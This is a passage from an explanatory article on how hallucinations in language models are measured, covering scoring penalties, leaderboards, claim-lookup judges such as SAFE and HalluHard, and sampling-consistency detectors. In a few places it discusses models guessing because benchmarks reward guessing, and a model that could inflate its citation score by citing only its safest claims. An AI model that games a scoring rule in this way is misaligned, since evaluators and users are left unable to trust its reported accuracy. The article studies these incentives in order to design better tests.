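| Questions not answered correctly | 100% | 17% | How often the model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one |

All three are reasonable to measure, and authors call each of them a hallucination rate. Ranking the models by accuracy reverses their order, since A has more right answers.

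This happens with real models as well. On the cleaned SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues' results for two OpenAI models work out as follows:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23.0% | 17.3% |
| Wrong | 73.5% | 23.1% |
| Not attempted | 3.5% | 59.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 76% | 57% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not correct | 95% | 28% |

A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gives more than three times as many false answers.

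The third rate needs the most care because it leaves out correct answers. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong has a rate of 100%, while one that gets 10 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 80 has a rate of 11%. Both give 10 wrong answers per 100 questions, and most people would rather use the first. The rate is useful for studying how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge, but it should always be reported with accuracy.

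### What should a wrong answer cost?

Combining the grades into one score means deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Plain accuracy gives both a 0, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations survive training in large part because developers tune and select models using tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

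Their proposed rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and charges a penalty $L$ for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected score from answering is

$$p-(1-p)L.$$

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when $p>L/(1+L)$. An evaluator who wants the model to answer only when it is more than $t$ confident therefore sets $L/(1+L)=t$, which gives

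$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At a confidence target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The totals for the two models over 100 questions are:

| Confidence target $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −100 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −400 | −50 |

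Model A leads only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a quarter of a point, which corresponds to a confidence target below 20%. Model B is right in 80% of its attempts, so its score stays positive until the target reaches 80%. At a target of 90%, both models score lower than they would by answering "I don't know" to every question.

SimpleQA's own headline metric, an F-score, is more lenient. It combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Model A scores 50% and model B scores 53%, a small gap for two models that differ so much. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score encourages guessing. On average, one more answer raises the score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so model B would gain by guessing whenever it was at least 27% sure. They suggest a fixed penalty for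 wrong answers for anyone willing to choose its size.

The penalty should depend on the harm a wrong answer can do. A wrong pub-quiz answer might warrant a penalty of 0, and a wrong drug dose a penalty far above 9. Kalai and colleagues doubt that developers could agree on penalties based on real harm, so they recommend stating the confidence target in the prompt and testing at several targets.

### Do models follow the stated rule?

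Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on SimpleQA with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also tried to reduce hallucinations by having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed.

With no rule in the prompt, the technique cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but, with a penalty of 1, raised its average score per question from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a technique that removed many false answers. When the prompt stated the rule, the technique improved the scores of all four models at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. It also raised all four scores slightly at a penalty of 0, where the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

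The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the technique, so they would have done better by never answering.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives a reason for caution about even the encouraging part of that result. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased. The models abstained more because the prompt offered that option, not because of the target.

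In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the target, but they still barely responded to the target. This result may not apply to the larger models in the *Nature* study, which did respond. But it shows that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is following the rule. An evaluator can check whether it is by asking the same questions at several targets. A model with stable beliefs should never decline a question at a 50% target and then answer it at 90%.

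Following the rule also requires a good estimate of $p$. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the same scoring rule and notes that an incentive doesn't give a model knowledge of how likely it is to be right. When Wei and colleagues asked models for their confidence on SimpleQA, the models consistently overstated it. Developers can use the penalty as a reward during training, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty trains the model for only one confidence threshold. A model trained with a penalty suited to trivia would answer medical questions even when its confidence was too low for medicine.

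A test can also reasonably leave the rule out of the prompt. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sends commercial retrieval products only the questions, then deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. The score then describes the product as customers get it, although a vendor could fairly object that the prompt didn't mention the penalty. A shop choosing a support assistant needs this kind of test, while a developer who wants to know whether a model can adjust its caution needs the rule in the prompt.

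### What current leaderboards report

The most prominent current test of this kind is *AA-Omniscience*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, which is much cheaper than paying annotators to write each one. The agent then revised vague questions. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case from 2020.

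Models get no tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. The grader uses a fourth label, "partially correct", for answers that are right but not precise enough, such as "25" when the verified figure is 24.8. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a penalty of 1. A model that abstained from every question would score zero, and only three of 36 models scored higher than that when the test launched.

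Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. Its hallucination rate uses the third denominator:

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads on both accuracy (79%) and the main score (67). The gap between those figures implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of the 21% it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly, must therefore be around 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Someone who saw only the hallucination rates would conclude that the top-scoring model was one of the least reliable.

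LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate on the earlier version, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate only by declining or partly answering nearly every question it can't get right, and a small model presumably can't get most of the test right.

News reports can easily misstate which questions a hallucination rate covers. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". But the rate covers only the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. The same article puts the model among those that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, so the 4.2% applies to at most 55% of them, and the model gives a wrong answer to no more than about 2.3% of all the questions.

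Developers' own reports have begun to use similar scores. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without tools. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The extra right and wrong answers nearly cancel out at a penalty of 1, but at a penalty of 3 the newer model would fall further behind. Readers can apply any penalty if they have separate counts of correct, wrong and declined answers, but they can't do so from the net score alone.

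These results aren't comparable with the OpenAI figures in the first section because those come from real conversations, where a smaller share of the questions are obscure and the answers are much longer.

### Where gold answers fall short

Errors in the answer key matter most when models score close to 100%. If about 3% of SimpleQA's answers are faulty, a model that answered every question correctly would score around 97%. Fan and colleagues cite scores of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 with web search. At that level, a difference of a point or two between models may only reflect how often their answers match the key's errors. Haas and colleagues also found near-perfect scores on their cleaned version of SimpleQA when models could use tools, and they recommend it only for testing what a model can recall without tools.

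That makes SimpleQA a poor test of a product that searches the web. Jackson and colleagues argue that recall still matters for such products, because a model needs some knowledge of a subject to write a good search query. But a closed-book score doesn't measure whether the product finds the right page or reads it correctly.

Models may also have seen the test questions in training. Moon found that 86 test questions overlapped with the data used to train one or more of the open models. Removing them didn't change the study's main conclusions, but Moon could check only because those developers had published their data, which isn't possible for outsiders with most commercial models. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private and compares scores on them with scores on its public questions. At launch, 86 models scored 0.2 points lower on average on the public questions than on the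 private ones. This gave no sign that models had benefited from seeing the public set, though a later comparison could differ.

Coverage is harder to fix. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and a third of the answers are dates. Cheng and colleagues require Wikipedia support for every answer in their closed-book test, so that each fact was probably in the models' training data. They start from questions that interest many users, which helps, but the test would still leave out a local council's parking rules or a shop's refund period. In the original AA-Omniscience results, models from three companies led in different subject areas, so a good overall score is weak evidence about any one subject.

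All these tests also use short-answer questions. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on them will also write accurate long answers. No answer key can list every true statement a biography might contain, so long answers need a method that looks up each claim. For an agent, a gold answer can check the final result but not the steps that led to it.

The shop from the earlier examples can avoid some of these problems by writing its own questions, having a second employee answer them independently, and keeping the questions and answers out of public documents. It should include some questions that its rules don't cover, which the assistant should decline to answer. With 200 questions, though, a measured error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a small improvement between two versions of the assistant could easily be due to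 chance.

### Answers that change

Most gold datasets avoid facts that change. SimpleQA includes a question about a character's partner in a particular season of a television series, and Cheng and colleagues accept only questions that concern permanent facts or state a date. This keeps the answers valid but removes the questions on which an out-of-date model is most likely to mislead someone.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started to test those questions directly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual queries, while others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People scored the replies on five criteria, including factuality, timeliness (whether the information was current) and consistency (whether the chatbot gave materially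 the same answer over time).

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Some of those replies could have passed a check against a simple "yes" or "no", so a gold answer needs to record where and when it applies.

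Asking every day also shows how much a chatbot's accuracy depends on timing. If it is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, a single test on either day would be misleading. But repetition alone can't show which day's answer was right, and the correct answer may change when the law does. Full Fact therefore needs both the repeated answers and a verified answer that its staff keep current.

That takes a lot of human work, which helps explain why there are only 22 questions. They are enough to reveal recurring faults, but too few to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in general. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises to publish the results in full, and the first report includes the questions and model answers so that others can check the scoring. But a developer could also use them to fix those 22 answers and leave similar ones wrong.

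The shop faces the same choice between stable questions and realistic ones. "How long was the refund period for an order placed on 1 March 2026?" has a permanent answer, but customers ask how long they have to return something. To use that question in a test, the shop has to store the date from which each answer applies and make someone responsible for replacing the answer when the policy changes.

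## How can long answers be checked by looking up their claims?

A scorer can check a biography of Marie Curie without an answer key by splitting it into claims and looking for evidence on each one, because the facts of Curie's life are on record. Free-form text therefore often has an external reference, although Braintrust's recipes list none for it. Unlike repeated sampling, a lookup can catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time, provided the scorer looks in the right place.

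### From Wikipedia to web search

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the method with *FActScore*. They asked models to write biographies of people who have a Wikipedia page, then scored each biography in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims, such as "Marie Curie was born in Kraków" and "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes".
2. A search step finds the passages on Curie's Wikipedia page that are closest to each claim.
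3. A second model decides whether those passages support the claim. The first claim fails because Curie was born in Warsaw, and the second passes.
4. The score is the share of supported claims, averaged over the biographies that the model agreed to write.

ChatGPT scored 58% when people checked its claims. The best automatic version estimated a model's score with an error of less than 2%. This doesn't mean that 98% of its individual verdicts were right, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed claims can cancel out in the average.

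Wikipedia is a fairly reliable reference, and using it means every model is checked against the same source. But the scorer marks true claims wrong when the page omits them, and most subjects have no page. Fan and colleagues cite earlier research that found models hallucinate more about subjects without a Wikipedia page, so a test restricted to people who have one probably understates how often models hallucinate.

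In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Their scorer, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. A model then writes a search query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

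SAFE agreed with human labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims from the FActScore biographies. The DeepMind team rechecked 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. But the original annotators had used Wikipedia, while the team could use anything found through Google. Some of the 76 human labels may have been correct according to Wikipedia, so the result partly reflects the change in reference source.

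SAFE also reads only snippets, the few lines a search engine shows for each result. The evidence for a true claim may be in a table or footnote that no snippet includes, and an ambiguous snippet can seem to support a false claim. In one case that Fan and colleagues describe, a model cited a real physics review for a claim about how hypothetical particles called leptoquarks could affect a rare decay. The review discusses that effect, but the snippets described it only in general terms, so SAFE rejected the claim.

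### Giving credit for saying enough

The share of claims that are supported is the answer's precision, and a model can get a perfect score by writing one safe sentence. The DeepMind team's remedy was to choose a target number of supported facts, $K$, and measure recall against it. For an answer with $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones,

$$P=\frac{S}{S+N},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

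An answer with no supported claims scores 0. With a target of 20 facts, four answers would score as follows:

| Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The formula deals with the two-claim answer, but in the last row an answer with 40 unsupported claims beats one with ten claims that are all supported. With $K=10$, the ten-claim answer would score 1.00 and the long one would stay at 0.75. The evaluator therefore has to set $K$ to the number of facts a reader wants, which may be two or three for a question about opening hours.

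Recall here also gives every supported claim equal credit, so a biography of Curie could reach the target of 20 supported claims without mentioning radioactivity. The coverage score for summaries avoids this because someone lists the essential facts first, but they have to do this for every question.

Other tests have the opposite problem and can favor longer answers. HealthBench, a set of tests for health advice, awards points for meeting the criteria in a rubric, and OpenAI notes that longer answers have more chances to meet them. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. This discourages padding, but it penalizes useful text, such as a warning, just as much.

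### Making the model name its sources

By 2025 the older tests had become too easy for the best models. A chart that OpenAI published for GPT-5 includes FActScore and LongFact, the DeepMind team's set of prompts for long answers. With web browsing on, the five models in the chart had average hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7%. Fan and colleagues add that GPT-5 models could reach about 1% on LongFact even without browsing.

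The HalluHard benchmark uses harder questions and requires the model to cite a source for each fact. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an existing verified set. The medical questions are based on published guidelines, and the research questions on paper abstracts, half from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. Domain experts reviewed all the questions.

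A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and asks a natural follow-up question, twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources next to the factual claims they support. (The coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks each of those as a whole for invented packages and functions.)

The citation gives the judge a definite place to look. For each claim, the judge has to check whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the SimpleQA paper. The SimpleQA paper exists and is cited correctly, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time, so a judge that checked only the title would have passed a false claim.

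The judge works like this:

1. It extracts claims that have a citation attached.
2. A planning model searches for evidence, for up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough.
3. In each round, the system typically downloads up to two web pages and one PDF. An embedding model then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge model gives a verdict on each of the two questions. If it can't decide, a model that can search the web by itself takes over.

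A claim counts as hallucinated if either verdict is no, and partial support counts as a no. Unlike SAFE, the judge has access to full texts, but with a long paper it still decides from excerpts, so it could miss a qualification in a passage that the embedding model didn't select.

### How often did the citations hold up?

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects with citations and checked up to five claims per response. These are the hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without search:

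| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 30.6% |

The published averages also include coding, where the rate is a share of responses instead of claims. Opus 4.5 had the lowest average with search, at 30.2%, and averaged 60.0% without it. GPT-5.2 thinking had the lowest average without search, at 53.8%.

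Search helped Opus much more than GPT-5.2, and it made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law. Since the benefit varied so much between two models of the same generation, newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra may not see a similar gain.

The two verdicts help explain the difference. The judge's instructions automatically fail the second question when the source can't be verified, so subtracting one published failure rate from the other gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. For research questions, this works out as:

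| Model | Source not verified | Real source, but no support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7% | 23% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references but hardly changed how often a real source failed to support the claim. A reader who only checks whether a few links work would wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

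Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDFs from their search results, and many research papers are published as PDFs. They found that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT cited more research papers. Some of Claude's lead may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read. A medical researcher might prefer a citation to the original trial, but this scoring gives no credit for it.

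Hallucination rates rose in later turns on all three subjects. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and they found that 4–20% of incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Most didn't reappear, so earlier mistakes can't be the whole explanation. The follow-up questions may also have asked about more obscure details.

More reasoning had mixed effects. On law, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed within two points across settings. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

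A separate experiment with 350 short questions included both invented and real but obscure artworks and papers. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that models guess about obscure items because they have encountered just enough information about them. A test that uses only invented names could therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be with real questions.

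### Can the judge be trusted?

Two postgraduates labelled the claims in ten responses to research questions, more than 120 claims in all. Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges with the labels the postgraduates agreed on.

| Judge | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
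| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The two people agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of claims.

The gap between 87.9% and 81.8% is only about seven claims, all from the same ten responses on one subject. In about half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about support and SAFE was wrong, SAFE lacked enough context. In the rest, the two judges differed in how strictly they interpreted the claim. The cases where SAFE lacked context are better evidence for downloading the sources than the percentages are.

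These are also raw agreement rates, not balanced accuracies. Without search, every model in the study failed on more than 75% of its research claims. If the ten responses were typical of those produced without search, a judge that marked every claim as a failure would have agreed with people at least three-quarters of the time.

In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of them on whether the source existed and 86% on whether it supported the claim. Seeing the judge's verdicts may have made the reviewer more likely to agree.

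Many of the disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected a citation of a real physics article because it gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. It also failed a claim that accurately described a book on learning but added sample questions for physics teachers that aren't in the book. The human labellers had passed both, but they disagreed with each other on similar cases because one wanted the source to use the claim's terms and the other accepted the same idea in different words.

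HalluHard fails a true statement if it has the wrong page number or is attached to the wrong paper, so its 30% is not the share of statements that are false. That may be the right standard for a court filing, but someone who only wants to know whether a treatment works needs a check on the claim itself.

### When the evidence is missing or wrong

When a search finds no evidence for a claim, the claim may be false, but it may also be true and either undocumented or documented somewhere the search didn't reach. HalluHard's judge counts a citation it can't verify as a hallucination. In the legal check, mistakes about whether a source existed happened most often because the search returned too little. In one case, the judge found the text of a real US appeals court opinion but rejected the correct citation because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers.

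By contrast, the instructions for legal claims tell the judge not to record a hallucination if a technical problem, such as a 404 ("page not found") error, stops it from opening the necessary page. An invented web address also gives a 404, so a fake link could go unrecorded, although the judge should often catch it by searching for the source by name.

A simple improvement is to report missing evidence separately from contradictions. Suppose a scorer checks 100 claims and finds support for 80, contradictions for 5 and nothing either way for 15. A single "unsupported" rate of 20% would combine the contradicted claims with the unresolved ones. If the scorer is right about the 85 supported or contradicted claims, the true error rate is between 5% and 20%. A person can then investigate some of the other 15 to narrow the range.

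Finding a page that supports a claim doesn't prove the claim either, because a web page can be as outdated as the shop's handbook. Counting pages that agree isn't a reliable fix, since several websites may have copied the same mistake. Fan and colleagues tell their legal judge to prefer official court websites and established legal databases. A team could go further and accept only listed sources, but then more true claims would have no evidence. It should also save a copy of each page the scorer used, because the same answer could pass one month and fail the next if a page changes.

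HalluHard also leaves out claims that have no citation, so a model could improve its score by citing sources only for the facts it is most likely to get right. Sampling a fixed number of claims from each response doesn't change the expected share of bad claims, although Fan and colleagues argue that it reduces the advantage of writing short answers. Five correct claims would still score better than thirty claims with three errors, so the score needs a measure like F1@K beside it.

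### The cost of looking things up

The searches for the ten labelled responses cost about $0.11. Most of the remaining cost was for GPT-5-mini, the judge model. HalluHard's judge cost about a third as much in total as the OpenAI model with web search and took roughly as long. The human labelling took around ten hours because the two postgraduates had to understand the papers before judging the claims.

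Some of the expense comes from treating every claim alike. *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) criticises SAFE and similar methods for using the same search procedure for every claim. If a report says that revenue rose 20%, from 2.0 to 2.5 billion dollars, a calculator will show that the rise was 25%, but another web search probably won't.

The LEAP system trains small models to plan each check. A larger model first tries different plans, learns from the ones that fail, and builds a collection of 1,889 strategies that use tools such as search, a calculator and a code interpreter. The training favours plans that reach the right verdict with few tool calls. Before the small model uses any tools, a critic predicts whether its plan will work and sends weak plans back for revision.

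LEAP outperformed fixed methods, including SAFE, on three benchmarks. But one of these, HaluEval, uses errors that ChatGPT was asked to write, and another, MMLU-Pro, consists of exam questions. Neither tests whether a small model can find the right paragraph in an obscure paper, which the models and judges in HalluHard found hardest.

### Citations in a long research report

AI research tools can produce reports with dozens of citations. A reader needs to know how many of the claims have a citation, and how many of the citations support the claims they are attached to.

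| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a citation | 60 | 100 |
| Cited claims that the source supports | 54 | 80 |
| Share of citations that hold up | 90% | 80% |
| Share of all claims with a supporting source | 54% | 80% |

HalluHard's method would favour report A, although B provides supporting sources for 26 more claims. B also has 20 bad citations, compared with A's 6, so someone who relies on the citations without opening them might still prefer A. Reporting both rates lets readers make that choice.

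Long reports also combine sources. One document may give the date of a merger and another the price, and a sentence that states both will fail if the judge reads either document alone. The scorer has to split the sentence or read the two documents together. Downloading each source once and reusing it for other claims has a limited benefit. On law, at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2's 1,477 sampled claims cited 920 different sources and Opus 4.5's 1,454 claims cited 1,073, so reuse would have avoided only 38% and 26% of downloads, respectively.

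Checking a random sample of claims gives an estimate of the whole report's accuracy, so not every claim has to be checked. A person can separately check the few claims that the report's main conclusion depends on. Those deserve a careful reading of the source even if the overall accuracy looks good.

### From benchmark prompts to flagged conversations

OpenAI has moved from LongFact and FActScore towards prompts that resemble real use. According to the news site Aigazine, the company's grading model marked 0.8% of GPT-5.2 thinking's claims as wrong and 5.8% of its responses as containing a major error. The figures for GPT-5 thinking were 1.1% and 7.3%.

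In HalluHard, GPT-5.2 thinking with search failed on 45.7% of its claims about law, research and medicine, more than 50 times the rate that OpenAI found. OpenAI used prompts that mirror ordinary ChatGPT conversations and counted incorrect claims. HalluHard used difficult questions and also failed true claims that had a faulty citation. Its figure is more relevant to a law firm, while OpenAI's is closer to what people asking everyday questions will experience.

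OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which users had flagged errors. It measured the share of responses with any error and how often the new model repeated the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning settings. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, but didn't say what the rate measured.

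The second measure is attractive because the flag already identifies the mistake, so if the user was right, a grader only needs to check whether the new answer repeats it. But a model can avoid the old error and make a new one, so OpenAI also needs the first measure. Both measures depend on errors that users noticed. People are likely to notice a wrong date for an event they attended, but much less likely to notice that a real paper doesn't support the sentence citing it. Unsupported citations of this kind were the most common failure in HalluHard's research questions.

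## What can be measured with no ground truth?

A lookup fails when nobody has published the fact, or when the only page about it is private or too obscure for a search to find. An evaluator can still ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If the model learned the answer firmly in training, the answers should agree. If it is guessing, they will probably vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given the same prompt, the model sometimes names the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The paper uses the term "confabulations" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and treats them as only one kind of hallucination.

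### Checking an answer against other samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use the model's other answers in place of a source document:

1. The model writes the main answer with randomness switched off.
2. It answers the same prompt 20 more times with randomness on.
3. A language model reads one of these samples at a time and decides whether it supports a given sentence of the main answer. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
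4. The sentence's score is the average over all the samples, and the answer's score is the average over its sentences.

If $x_n$ is the verdict from sample $n$, the score of a sentence is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_n.$$

If a biography of Marie Curie says she came from Kraków and only 2 of the 20 samples support that, the sentence scores 0.9. A sample that never mentions Curie's birthplace also counts as a "no", so a true detail the model rarely includes can look suspicious.

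Four other versions replace the yes-or-no prompt with BERTScore, an entailment model, generated questions or word counts. These methods have much the same strengths and weaknesses here as when the reference is a document.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found errors in 73% of the sentences, so the results come from a model far less accurate than today's. Their main measure is the share of flagged sentences that contain errors, averaged over all cutoffs, and random flagging would score 73%. The prompted version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4%, compared with 87.5% for the best score based on GPT-3's own word probabilities. Cutting the number of samples from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

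Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised that correlation from 0.78 to 0.86, so samples are a somewhat worse substitute for a good reference.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
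2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where $p_i$ is the share of probability in group $i$:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Grouping answers by meaning stops differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these are treated as three answers and 0.33 if the first two are merged.

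The original version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues also offer a version that only counts answers, so it works with a model that returns nothing but text. With ten samples, three questions might come out like this:

| Question | Ten answers | $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Where did Marie Curie's life begin? | Warsaw 9, Kraków 1 | 0.33 |
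| When did a small town's library open? | 1911 four times, 1924 three, 1908 two, 1932 one | 1.28 |
| How long is the shop's refund period? | 30 days, ten times (the rule is 14) | 0 |

For Curie, the sum is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.33. For the library answers, it is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230, or 1.28. With ten samples, the maximum is ln 10, or 2.30, which occurs when no two answers agree. The refund assistant, which uses the old handbook, gets the best possible score for a false answer.

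Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score. If the customer received "Kraków", the entropy would still be a low 0.33, even though nine of the ten samples disagree with that answer. SelfCheckGPT avoids this problem by comparing each sample with the answer the user received. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) cites experiments in which such comparisons outperformed other ways of using samples.

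### The early results for semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted errors on trivia questions better than ordinary entropy. Farquhar and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on five datasets and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, drawing ten samples per question. Its AUROC averaged 79.0% over the 30 combinations, compared with 69.1% for ordinary entropy and 69.8% for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

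Those were good results in 2024, but the test suited the method. The questions called for one-sentence answers, which the models had to give from memory. Two of the datasets normally come with a passage containing the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues removed the passages because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. The 79.0% is therefore poor evidence about RAG, where the prompt includes such a passage.

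Longer texts need an extra step because one sample of a biography might start with the person's family and another with their job, even if both are accurate. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and they calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Ranking claims by entropy put false ones above true ones more reliably than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The method multiplies the number of model calls by the number of claims.

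### When every sample repeats the error

As the refund answers show, the main weakness of all these methods is that they miss false claims the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy isn't designed to catch such errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect. They drew 15 samples for each wrong answer and called the error "self-consistent" if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They then tested detectors on two separate sets of errors from four models, using trivia and science questions:

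| Detector | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
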